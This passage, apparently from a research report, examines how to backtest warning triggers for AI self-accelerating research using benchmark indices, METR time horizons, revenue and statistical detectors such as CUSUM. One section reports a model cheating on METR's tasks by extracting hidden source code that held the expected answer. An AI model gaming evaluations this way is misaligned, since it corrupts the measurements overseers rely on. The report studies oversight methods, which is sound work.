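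Two lines nearly always fit better than one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7 respectively. When Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line scored better about 90 percent of the time on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC. This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence of when or by how much.

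| Quantity | Best estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The best estimate of the speed-up is below 2, so a trigger that compared the two fitted slopes would not have fired, although the trigger on 12-month gains did. The interval for the baseline also matters a great deal, because the threshold is twice the baseline. The next table repeats the backtest on the newer scores with other baselines from Epoch's interval.

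| Baseline | Threshold | First fires | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 17 December 2024 | On at least until 1 September 2026, except for one week in April 2026 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 December 2024 | Off from 12 September 2025, except for 29 days |
| 8.3 | 16.7 | 31 March 2025 | Off from 12 September 2025, except for six days |
| 11 | 22 | Never | The largest gain was 20.0 |

Rounding the baseline from 8.3 to 8 makes the first alarm three and a half months earlier. The alarm is on nearly all the time if the baseline is set at one end of Epoch's interval, and never goes off if it is set at the other.

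Epoch had not compared its bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would represent gradual acceleration without a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison. It tested eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to early data and checked its predictions against later AI models, then repeated the process with one more observation each time. The main measure was the prediction error over the following six months.

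Epoch ran this contest on the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark. On the first three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) and one for all other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of acceleration.

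On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not trained them for such conditions. Only about a year of the data also came from before reasoning models, which would make a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

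The split between reasoning models and others also helps explain why the trigger flickers. In Epoch's September 2026 analysis, the trend line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. A one-off jump like this raises every 12-month gain that spans it, so its effect disappears after a year. The trigger could therefore fire and then switch off even if the pace were the same before and after the jump.

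Epoch links the break to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. If this is right, the December 2024 alarm was false, because a new training method raised the scores, not AI research automation. A regulator relying only on the ECI could not have told which of the two was the cause.

As one precaution, Epoch repeated the contest with each gain spread evenly over the days between two records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. This would smooth the readings, but nobody can calculate today's value until the next record arrives, so the method is much better for studying the past than for raising an alarm.

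### Triggers on time horizons and AI-written code

METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon at 196 days over the full series and 89 days since 2024. Horizons have therefore grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, and a trigger with a threshold of 2 for this ratio would have fired by January 2026. The ratio probably understates the change, because the full series includes the fast years. But Epoch tested METR's original series for a single change in growth rate, as it had with the ECI, and found an acceleration of only 40 percent, in October 2024. The newer tasks and the different way of dividing the years are enough to move the indicator across the threshold.

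A 12-month version is closer to the ECI trigger. A doubling time of 196 days means 1.86 doublings a year, so a trigger set at twice that pace requires 3.7 doublings, or roughly 13-fold growth. Applied mechanically to METR's original estimates, it fires on 14 March 2023, because GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes was 5.2 doublings above the record a year earlier, 0.15 minutes. But that earlier record belonged to a model from May 2020, and the list contains nothing in between. Over the 1,020 days between the two models, the doubling time was 198 days, almost exactly the baseline. The alarm came entirely from the gap in the data, and it would have lasted a year.

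If the backtest starts in March 2024, when both ends of the 12-month window have a recent model, the trigger never fires on the original estimates. The highest reading is 3.4 doublings in April 2025, with the release of OpenAI's o3.

The result for 2026 is different on the newer tasks, where the trigger was on after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the time horizon as 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 40 minutes for o1, which held the record a year earlier. That is an 18-fold increase, or 4.2 doublings. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean 2.9 doublings, which would have left the trigger off, and the high end would mean 6.6. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little was left to show the limit of its abilities. Lee concludes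 that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20 percent and of earlier ones by less.

The horizon at an 80 percent success rate might seem to offer a second opinion. However, METR (2026) explains that it is not fully independent. METR describes each model's results with a curve that has only two parameters, which amount to the 50 percent horizon h and a steepness s. The 80 percent horizon then follows from the same two numbers:

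log(80 percent horizon) = log h − 1.39/s

Because one curve has to fit all of a model's results, better performance on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80 percent horizon. A composite that included both horizons would largely count the same evidence twice.

Code-share triggers are the hardest to assign dates to. A trigger set at 50 percent was on by October 2026 at the companies that, according to the RAND paper, say AI writes most of their new code. But "most" does not show when the share passed 50 percent or whether it had also passed 80 percent. A code-share trigger is also likely to fire only once and then provide no further information, because the share stays above the threshold unless a company goes back to writing code by hand.

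| Trigger | When it first fires |
|---|---|
| ECI gains 16 points in 12 months | 17 December 2024 |
| Time horizon grows 13-fold in 12 months, original tasks | 14 March 2023, because of the gap; without the gap, not by November 2025 |
| Time horizon grows 13-fold in 12 months, newer tasks | On by 5 February 2026 |
| Time horizon trend since 2024 is twice as fast as the full trend | By January 2026 |
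| AI writes 50 percent of a company's code | By October 2026 at several companies, exact date unknown |
| AI writes 80 percent of a company's code | Unknown |

### Combining the indicators

Only the ECI and METR's time horizons have enough dated readings for a composite. Dividing each indicator's 12-month gain by its baseline, which is 8 points for the ECI and 1.86 doublings for the horizon, can put them in the same units. A ratio of 2 means twice the usual pace for either indicator, and the composite fires when the weighted average of the ratios reaches 2.

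With equal weights, this happened on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The ECI reading was 2.43 and the horizon reading 1.83, for an average of 2.13. The composite switched off on 20 June and was on again from 7 August to 12 September. Its first alarm came four months later than the first alarm from the ECI alone.

With 75 percent of the weight on the ECI, the date moves forward by only 16 days, to 31 March. With 75 percent on the horizon, the composite peaks at 1.98 and never fires. The full range of weights gives five possible results.

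| Weight on the ECI | First alarm |
|---|---|
| 94 to 100 percent | 17 December 2024 |
| 91 to 93 percent | 24 February 2025 |
| 68 to 90 percent | 31 March 2025 |
| 28 to 67 percent | 16 April 2025 |
| 0 to 27 percent | Not by November 2025, when the original horizon estimates end |

The alarm can begin only on the day of a record-setting release, so changing the weights can move it to a different release, prevent it, or have no effect. The first alarm came on the same day whether the ECI's weight was 30 or 65 percent, but at 25 percent there was no alarm. The threshold was at least as important as the weights. Raising it from 2 to 2.2 would have prevented the equal-weight composite from ever firing.

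The two indicators also overlap, so once one has triggered, an alarm from the other would add only modest evidence. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that 5 points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the ECI trigger's 16 points equal 3.2 doublings, while the horizon trigger requires 3.7. The ECI trigger is therefore easier to set off, which accounts for some of the difference between the two dates without any disagreement about progress.

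Measures of a different kind could help with the overlap. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, looked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. He found hints of acceleration in several of them but judged that it was too early to tell. The rental price of chips, for instance, had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year but had just risen by 30 percent in four months. AI making each chip more valuable could explain the rise, but so could a short-lived surge in demand.

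Todd's revenue figures can serve as a third indicator in the composite. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. With 2024 as the baseline and growth measured in doublings, the reading for 2025 is 1.33. A composite that gives the ECI, time horizons and revenue equal weight peaks at 1.87 in 2025, so it never fires. The backtest has an advantage here because it uses the full-year revenue figure, which nobody knew in April. Adding a third indicator changed the result more than shifting the weight of the first two between 28 and 67 percent.

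Todd points out that the growth rate of AI companies' combined revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. For example, if one company with 90 percent of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another with 10 percent grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

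### Slower growth on companies' own tasks

All these backtests assume that benchmark scores and horizons track real progress. Naam argues that they greatly exaggerate it, citing OpenAI and Google data on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths in the companies' own work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's own figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly six hours (41 times Google's figure) and nine hours (33 times OpenAI's).

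METR expected some of this gap. An expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If the full factor of ten applied here, benchmarks would still overstate, by a factor of three or four, the length of real tasks that models can complete. Epoch's experience also suggests a gap between benchmarks and real work. In November 2026 it tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues on different grounds that METR's 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

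A trigger based on growth can tolerate errors in the level. If every horizon were 33 times too long, the number of doublings in a year would be the same, and so would all the dates above. Naam's claim about growth is therefore more serious for a warning system than his claim about the level. He finds that OpenAI's real task length at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If so, a trigger based on METR's horizons could fire while work inside companies was speeding up much less.

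The evidence for this is still thin, covering only five months at one company, since Google published figures for just one period. The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate at a given task length can stay level while the models get better. METR's productivity trial had a similar problem when it lost the tasks that AI helped with most. Naam's data could still make a better indicator than any benchmark, because they come from the work that self-acceleration would speed up. A 12-month trigger will need a longer, consistently collected series.

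The past growth of METR's horizons also isn't enough to predict how fast they will grow next. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the newer estimates. All four match the existing data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

Errors in the level do matter for a trigger with a fixed threshold, such as the proposal to halt development once the 50 percent horizon passes two months. Two months is about 330 working hours, or 4.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. Horizons would reach two months around April 2027 if they doubled every 89 days, and around August 2028 if they doubled every 196 days. If the 50 percent horizons were also 33 times too long, models would need another five doublings before they could do two months of real work. The halt would then come 15 months too early at the faster pace and 2.7 years at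 the slower one.

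## What backtests can and cannot establish

Suppose a trigger did not fire in any of the 28 quarters from late 2019 to autumn 2026, and everyone agrees that there was no self-acceleration in that time. Its confusion matrix would then have 28 true negatives and zeros in the other three cells.

| | Self-acceleration under way | No self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 0 hits | 0 false alarms |
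| Trigger stays silent | 0 misses | 28 correct silences |

The false-alarm rate comes from the right-hand column and is 0 out of 28. The hit rate, the share of quarters with self-acceleration in which the trigger fires, comes from the left-hand column and is undefined, because it is 0 out of 0. A trigger that could never fire because of a programming error would produce the same results.

### How much a clean record shows

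No false alarms in 28 quarters doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Let q be the probability of a false alarm in an ordinary quarter. If the quarters are independent, the probability of 28 silent ones in a row is (1 − q)²⁸. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of q that would make such a run only 5 percent likely:

(1 − q)²⁸ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/28) ≈ 0.10

The record is therefore still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent a quarter, or about 35 percent a year (1 − 0.90⁴). A single false alarm in the 28 quarters would raise these upper bounds to 16 percent a quarter and 50 percent a year. Showing that the annual rate is below 5 percent would require 58 ordinary years without a false alarm.

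The actual records are shorter. An ECI trigger with a threshold of 22 points never fired, but its readings cover only about ten quarters, so the bounds are 26 percent a quarter and 70 percent a year.

Quarters are also not independent, because consecutive readings of a 12-month gain share nine months of data. If the four quarters of a year always gave the same result, 28 quarters would amount to seven observations, and the bound for a single quarter would rise from 10 to 35 percent. If a new training method affected readings for two years at a time, there would be only three and a half observations, and the bound for either a quarter or a year would be about 58 percent.

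A backtest with no false alarms is still useful to someone who already has an estimate of the hit rate. When a trigger fires, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is at most 10 percent and the trigger would fire in 80 percent of quarters with self-acceleration, the ratio is at least 8. If the trigger would fire in only 5 percent of those quarters, the ratio could be as low as 0.5, and the alarm would be evidence against self-acceleration. The backtest can't show which of these hit rates is closer to the truth.

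### Rules chosen with hindsight

An analyst today knows that AI progress sped up around 2024 and can use the earlier years as the baseline, but the speedup was much less obvious at the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She was unsure whether the recent pace was faster than that trend, so she raised her median only to 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledges that by March her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. A backtest that uses 2024 as the turning point therefore tests the trigger using knowledge that a careful forecaster lacked well over a year later.

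Analysts can also disagree about which period is normal. Epoch's baseline for the ECI ends in April 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The period Epoch treats as an acceleration is therefore roughly the one METR treats as normal. On the ECI, doubling the earlier pace takes about 17 points a year and doubling the later one takes 31, so a 20-point year would count as a doubling only against the earlier baseline. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look more dramatic.

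The risk of a misleading backtest grows with the number of rules an analyst tries. In finance, people who test many trading rules on the same price history will find a few that did well by luck, a problem called backtest overfitting. The same can happen with triggers. Two indicators, five baselines, five window lengths and two thresholds make 100 variants. Suppose each has a true false-alarm rate of 15 percent a quarter. Any one variant has about a 1 percent chance of raising no false alarms in 28 quarters, but if the variants are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one raises none. An analyst who reported only that variant would claim that its false-alarm rate is at most 10 percent a quarter, when the true rate is 15 percent.

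Correcting for 100 attempts raises the bound to 24 percent a quarter. This correction is probably too strict because variants of the same indicator tend to trigger at the same time, but calculating the right one requires a list of everything the analyst tried.

There is also very little data to test the rules on. The newer time horizons that METR (2026) released in January covered 14 models, 11 of which had set records. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. A few tasks can therefore decide whether a trigger fires. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mostly because of its high scores on the five from RE-Bench. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)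 On the full set, Opus 4.6's horizon is 18 times o1's, which is enough to fire the trigger that requires 13-fold growth in 12 months. On private tasks only, it is about 11 times o1's and the trigger does not fire, even if o1's horizon also shifts by the 5 to 10 percent typical of other models.

METR's work at Anthropic had the same difficulty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Someone who chose the method after seeing these results could decide whether a threshold of 2 was met. Publishing the whole range, as METR did, protects well against this. For a trigger, the equivalent is to write down the rule before the data arrive and not change it afterwards.

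### Data that change afterwards

A backtest usually runs on today's version of the data, but a regulator in 2025 would have had to use the 2025 version. METR's January 2026 update shows how different the two can be. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it changed the definition or estimated human time of another 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The table applies two triggers to both versions of the data.

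| | Original tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Growth between them | 6.6-fold | 16.7-fold |
| Trigger at 13-fold growth in 12 months | Off | **On** |
| Doubling time, full series | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Ratio of the two | 1.8 | 2.2 |
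| Trigger at a ratio of 2 | Off | **On** |

The 12-month trigger fires in February 2025 when it is calculated on the newer tasks, but not when it is calculated on the data available that spring. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate for a model that was more than a year old by then. The trigger on the ratio fires without any new model being involved.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite an improvement. The later estimate may well be more accurate, but a warning system running before the update would not have produced it. Readers can also mistake a revised estimate for a new development in AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and called the faster estimates the most relevant part of the release.

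METR's March 2026 correction, which removed a penalty on steep curves from the fitting procedure, mattered less. It cut estimates by up to 20 percent, which is at most about a third of a doubling, so it could change only a reading already close to the threshold.

Triggers based on growth rates are less sensitive to measurement error than triggers based on levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a change of less than 10 percent can matter here, since a doubling time of 97 days instead of 89 would lower the ratio in the table from 2.2 to about 2.0, right at the threshold. ErnestScribbler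 also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate as well as the levels.

To keep later revisions out of a backtest, researchers need to save a dated copy of every dataset and run the backtest on the copy that existed at the time. This is at least partly possible for time horizons, because METR's public data include both the original and the newer estimates.

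### When the measurements run out

METR's time horizons depend on having some tasks that a model fails. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the suite it had enlarged only a month earlier as "nearly saturated". According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

METR's (2026) June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what happens to a trigger at this limit. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating attempts. A year earlier, o3 held the record at about two hours.

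| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Growth in 12 months | Trigger at 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 5.6-fold | Off |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 35-fold | **On** |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 130-fold | **On** |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a rule written in advance would have kept the trigger from firing. But METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was probably sensible, but it means METR relied partly on the long-term trend to judge whether the model had departed from that trend.

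Near the limit of what a task suite can measure, a better model can get a lower reading. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length. The change hardly affected any other model, because there were enough difficult tasks to constrain their curves. A backtest on earlier models would therefore not have revealed the problem.

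METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were still becoming harder to measure. If self-acceleration raises capabilities quickly, models will also use up the available tests quickly. Backtests on years without an intelligence explosion would then overstate how precise the readings would be during one.

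### Unreleased models and changing relationships

Public data date each advance by its release, although companies may have trained the model months earlier. Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR published its assessment of the company on 5 November 2026. Their training had ended in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation.

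Models may be in use inside a company before their public release, so an analyst with only public data might mark a quarter 0, meaning no acceleration, when acceleration had already begun inside a company. A trigger that did not fire that quarter would then be scored as correct even though it had missed the acceleration. The delay between internal use and release may also grow during self-acceleration. If companies keep their best research models for themselves, as half of the researchers who gave a clear view in the 2025 interviews expected, estimates based on past releases would be too short.

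The relationship between benchmarks and research could change too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between them is already widening, and OpenAI's records in *Research acceleration* partly support him. Agents working alone succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code for running models, so it is hard to tell from one average which parts of research have sped up.

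But the same records show faster growth at a lower success rate. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the task length at which they succeed 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least close to METR's long-run trend. Naam's much slower growth is for a success rate of 80 percent. His figure is more relevant if AI research mostly needs reliable agents, but the lower success rate may matter more if researchers can run many attempts and keep the best.

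Past data can't show which of these is right for a company where AI systems do most of the research, because the data come from years when people chose the experiments and checked the results.

### Whether December 2024 was a false alarm

So far, the backtests have treated every past quarter as ordinary, though some people would dispute that. The 16-point ECI trigger first fired in December 2024, and the 22-point trigger never fired. Which trigger did better depends on whether that month was in fact ordinary.

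| If December 2024 was | Threshold of 16 points | Threshold of 22 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | False alarm | Correct silence |
| The start of the event | Hit | Miss |

Someone who defines the event as unusually fast progress from any cause could reasonably call the alarm an early success. Governments may need to respond to fast progress whether AI systems or people cause it. Under Anthropic's definition, which requires automation to be a substantial cause, it looks like a false alarm. Reasoning models can explain the fast progress, and Lorica reports METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably played the larger role at Anthropic as late as the end of 2025. It would be surprising if AI assistance had been driving the whole industry a year earlier.

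Relabelling the episode would not fix the backtest, however. It would change the lower threshold's hit rate from undefined to 1 out of 1, but at 95 percent confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 5 percent.

The label for the summer of 2026 is harder to settle. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. thezvi quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed. The ECI trigger was off in July and August, so it was either correct or missed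 the acceleration it was meant to detect.

More access does not remove the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Backtests can also be circular. METR's case for an acceleration rests partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. If an analyst labels 2026 as the event because that index rose faster, then tests a trigger on the same index, the trigger is almost bound to do well. The labels have to come from evidence that the trigger doesn't use, such as records of what AI systems contributed to each model.

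### What backtests are good for

Backtests are much better at rejecting triggers than at approving them. With a baseline of 6 points a year, the ECI trigger was on for about two thirds of the period from March 2024 to September 2026. If those were ordinary times, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.5, even if self-acceleration would be certain to set it off. A regulator could drop this trigger, or use it only to request more data, without knowing anything about its hit rate. (A person who thinks that self-acceleration began in 2024 would object, but would then have to defend that label.)

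A backtest can also measure how late the data arrive. According to its log of updates, METR published a horizon for o3 on the day of the model's release, for Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days, and for Gemini 3 Pro after 77 days. The August 2026 copy of the log still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A trigger that fires on the release date in a backtest could therefore have fired more than two months later in practice, or not at all. The total delay also includes the months a model may spend inside the company before release and the time an indicator needs to register a real acceleration. Only simulations can estimate the time the indicator needs.

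Finally, an analyst who runs a backtest learns whether she can compute the trigger at all. She could not do so for the share of code written by AI, because companies have not published enough dated figures. The proposed halt at a 50 percent horizon of two months has a similar problem, because none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours in March 2026. A regulator who adopted that rule would need tasks about ten times as long, with credible estimates of how long people take on them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

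## Testing triggers on simulated accelerations

An analyst can test how long a trigger would take to detect self-acceleration by adding an artificial acceleration to past data, which contains no real example to test on. She picks a start date, raises every later reading by the amount that faster progress would have added, and runs the trigger on the altered series. The time from the start date to the first alarm is the detection delay. She repeats this with other start dates and speed-ups, then counts false alarms on the unaltered series.

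For example, suppose an extra 15 ECI points a year had begun on 1 April 2026. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, would have scored about 2.8 points more, raising its 12-month gain from 15.4 points to 18.3, so the 16-point trigger would have fired by that day. Now suppose the extra progress had begun on 10 June. Epoch's table has no new record between then and 1 September, when the data end, so if the analyst alters only the record-setting models, the trigger can't respond for almost 12 weeks, however large the acceleration. She should alter every model, because with faster progress a model that narrowly missed the record might have set one. Even then, the test keeps the actual release dates, although a company whose research had sped up might release models more often.

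### Simulated outbreaks in real clinic records

Public health researchers also lacked cases when they tested systems for detecting bioterror attacks. These systems monitor daily counts of symptoms for unusual rises, before doctors have confirmed a diagnosis. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* describes a test of seven detection algorithms. The researchers simulated a crop-dusting plane releasing anthrax spores and estimated how many people would fall ill. They added a proportionate share of these cases to real counts of respiratory complaints among about 250,000 patients in eastern Massachusetts.

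They scored the algorithms by how often each one detected an attack and by its predicted effect on lives, years of healthy life and costs. A test of AI triggers could also score predicted outcomes, because an alarm that comes after a company has automated its research is much less useful than one that comes six months earlier.

*A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) tested six algorithms on real counts of four groups of symptoms in the Seattle area, with 310 different simulated outbreaks added. Each algorithm was set to raise an alert on 1 percent of days. Fixing this rate makes the comparison fair, since an algorithm that raises an alert every day would otherwise look like the fastest detector. With daily data, a 1 percent rate means an alert every 100 days, but for AI indicators measured quarterly it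 would mean one every 25 years.

The choice of simulated outbreaks matters as much as the choice of algorithm. *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* used outbreaks in which the expected number of extra cases rises steadily each day, much as AI capabilities would move further from their old trend during an acceleration. According to *A software tool for creating simulated outbreaks to benchmark surveillance systems*, the simulated outbreaks have to reflect the variety of threats a system might face. For AI, the simulations would include sudden accelerations, gradual ones, and some in which only one company speeds up.

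### How quickly a benchmark index shows a doubling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran such a test on the statistical method behind the ECI. They simulated all of the data instead of altering real scores. Their method gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

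A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In the simulation, capabilities rise in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rise faster. Benchmarks get harder at a constant pace throughout. One example has 30 benchmarks and 600 models over ten years. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5 percent or above 95 percent because they are of little use for measuring capability.

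The detector uses only these scores. It estimates the models' capabilities from them and fits the same kind of bent line that Epoch used to locate the April 2024 break. It reports an acceleration if the line is steeper after the bend by more than a set factor.

With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The detector did not find a fourfold or eightfold acceleration much sooner than a doubling, perhaps because fitting the line after the bend takes several new models however steep it is.

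In simulations without any acceleration, the detector still reported one 38 percent of the time on average, ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it detected every real doubling, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a starting probability of 5 percent to 12 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right for evidence this weak.

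The simulated data are also tidier than real data. All of the models lie close to the trend, so none holds the record for a year as GPT-4 did. The published formula adds noise to capabilities only before the acceleration, and if the code does the same, the acceleration is easier to see than a real one would be. The delay of two to three months is therefore probably optimistic. On real scores, the detector estimated the 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just short of a doubling.

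### Delay against false alarms

Small accelerations take longer to detect than large ones. Suppose the ECI normally rises by 15 points a year, and monthly readings scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the pace of progress doubles, the index gains an extra 15 points a year, so after three months it is 3.75 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the old trend. If progress becomes only 1.3 times as fast, the extra gain is 4.5 points a year, and the index takes ten months to rise that far above the old trend. Under these assumptions, if progress becomes m times as fast, reaching 2.5 standard deviations takes 3/(m − 1) months.

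The regulator could respond earlier by lowering the threshold to 2 standard deviations, but ordinary noise would then cause a false alarm about every 3.7 years instead of every 13. A better option is to use several readings together, because a run of moderately high readings is stronger evidence than any one of them. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, does this with a running total:

S(this month) = max(0, S(last month) + z − k)

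Here z is this month's departure from the trend in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the detector subtracts each month to stop ordinary noise from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a quiet year doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h.

Under the 1.3-fold acceleration, the expected departure is 0.25 in the first month and grows by 0.25 each month. With an allowance of 0.5, the CUSUM total is still zero after two months, reaches 1.5 after five, and passes 5 in month eight. The table compares detectors using delays calculated this way, without noise. The false-alarm figures for CUSUM come from a standard approximation.

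| Detector | Average time between false alarms | Notices a doubling | Notices a 1.3-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading at 2.5 | 13 years | Month 3 | Month 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 10 years | Month 3 | Month 7 |
| One reading at 3 | 62 years | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 78 years | Month 4 | Month 8 |

With roughly the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM detects the small speed-up three or four months sooner. It has no such advantage for a doubling, which soon produces readings high enough to stand out on their own. As with a single reading, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, so the regulator has to weigh one against the other.

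These figures assume that the regulator knows the normal trend exactly and that each month's noise is independent, but neither is true of the ECI. A record stands until another model beats it, so one unusually good model can keep readings high for several months. The trend is also uncertain, since Epoch's interval for the pace after April 2024 runs from 13 to 18 points a year. If the normal pace is really 18 and the regulator assumes 15, the index drifts away from the assumed trend without any acceleration. A single reading reaches 2.5 standard deviations after 15 months, but the CUSUM with a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm in month nine. Because CUSUM adds up deviations over time, it is sensitive to small errors in the baseline as well as to small speed-ups.

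### Generating whole histories

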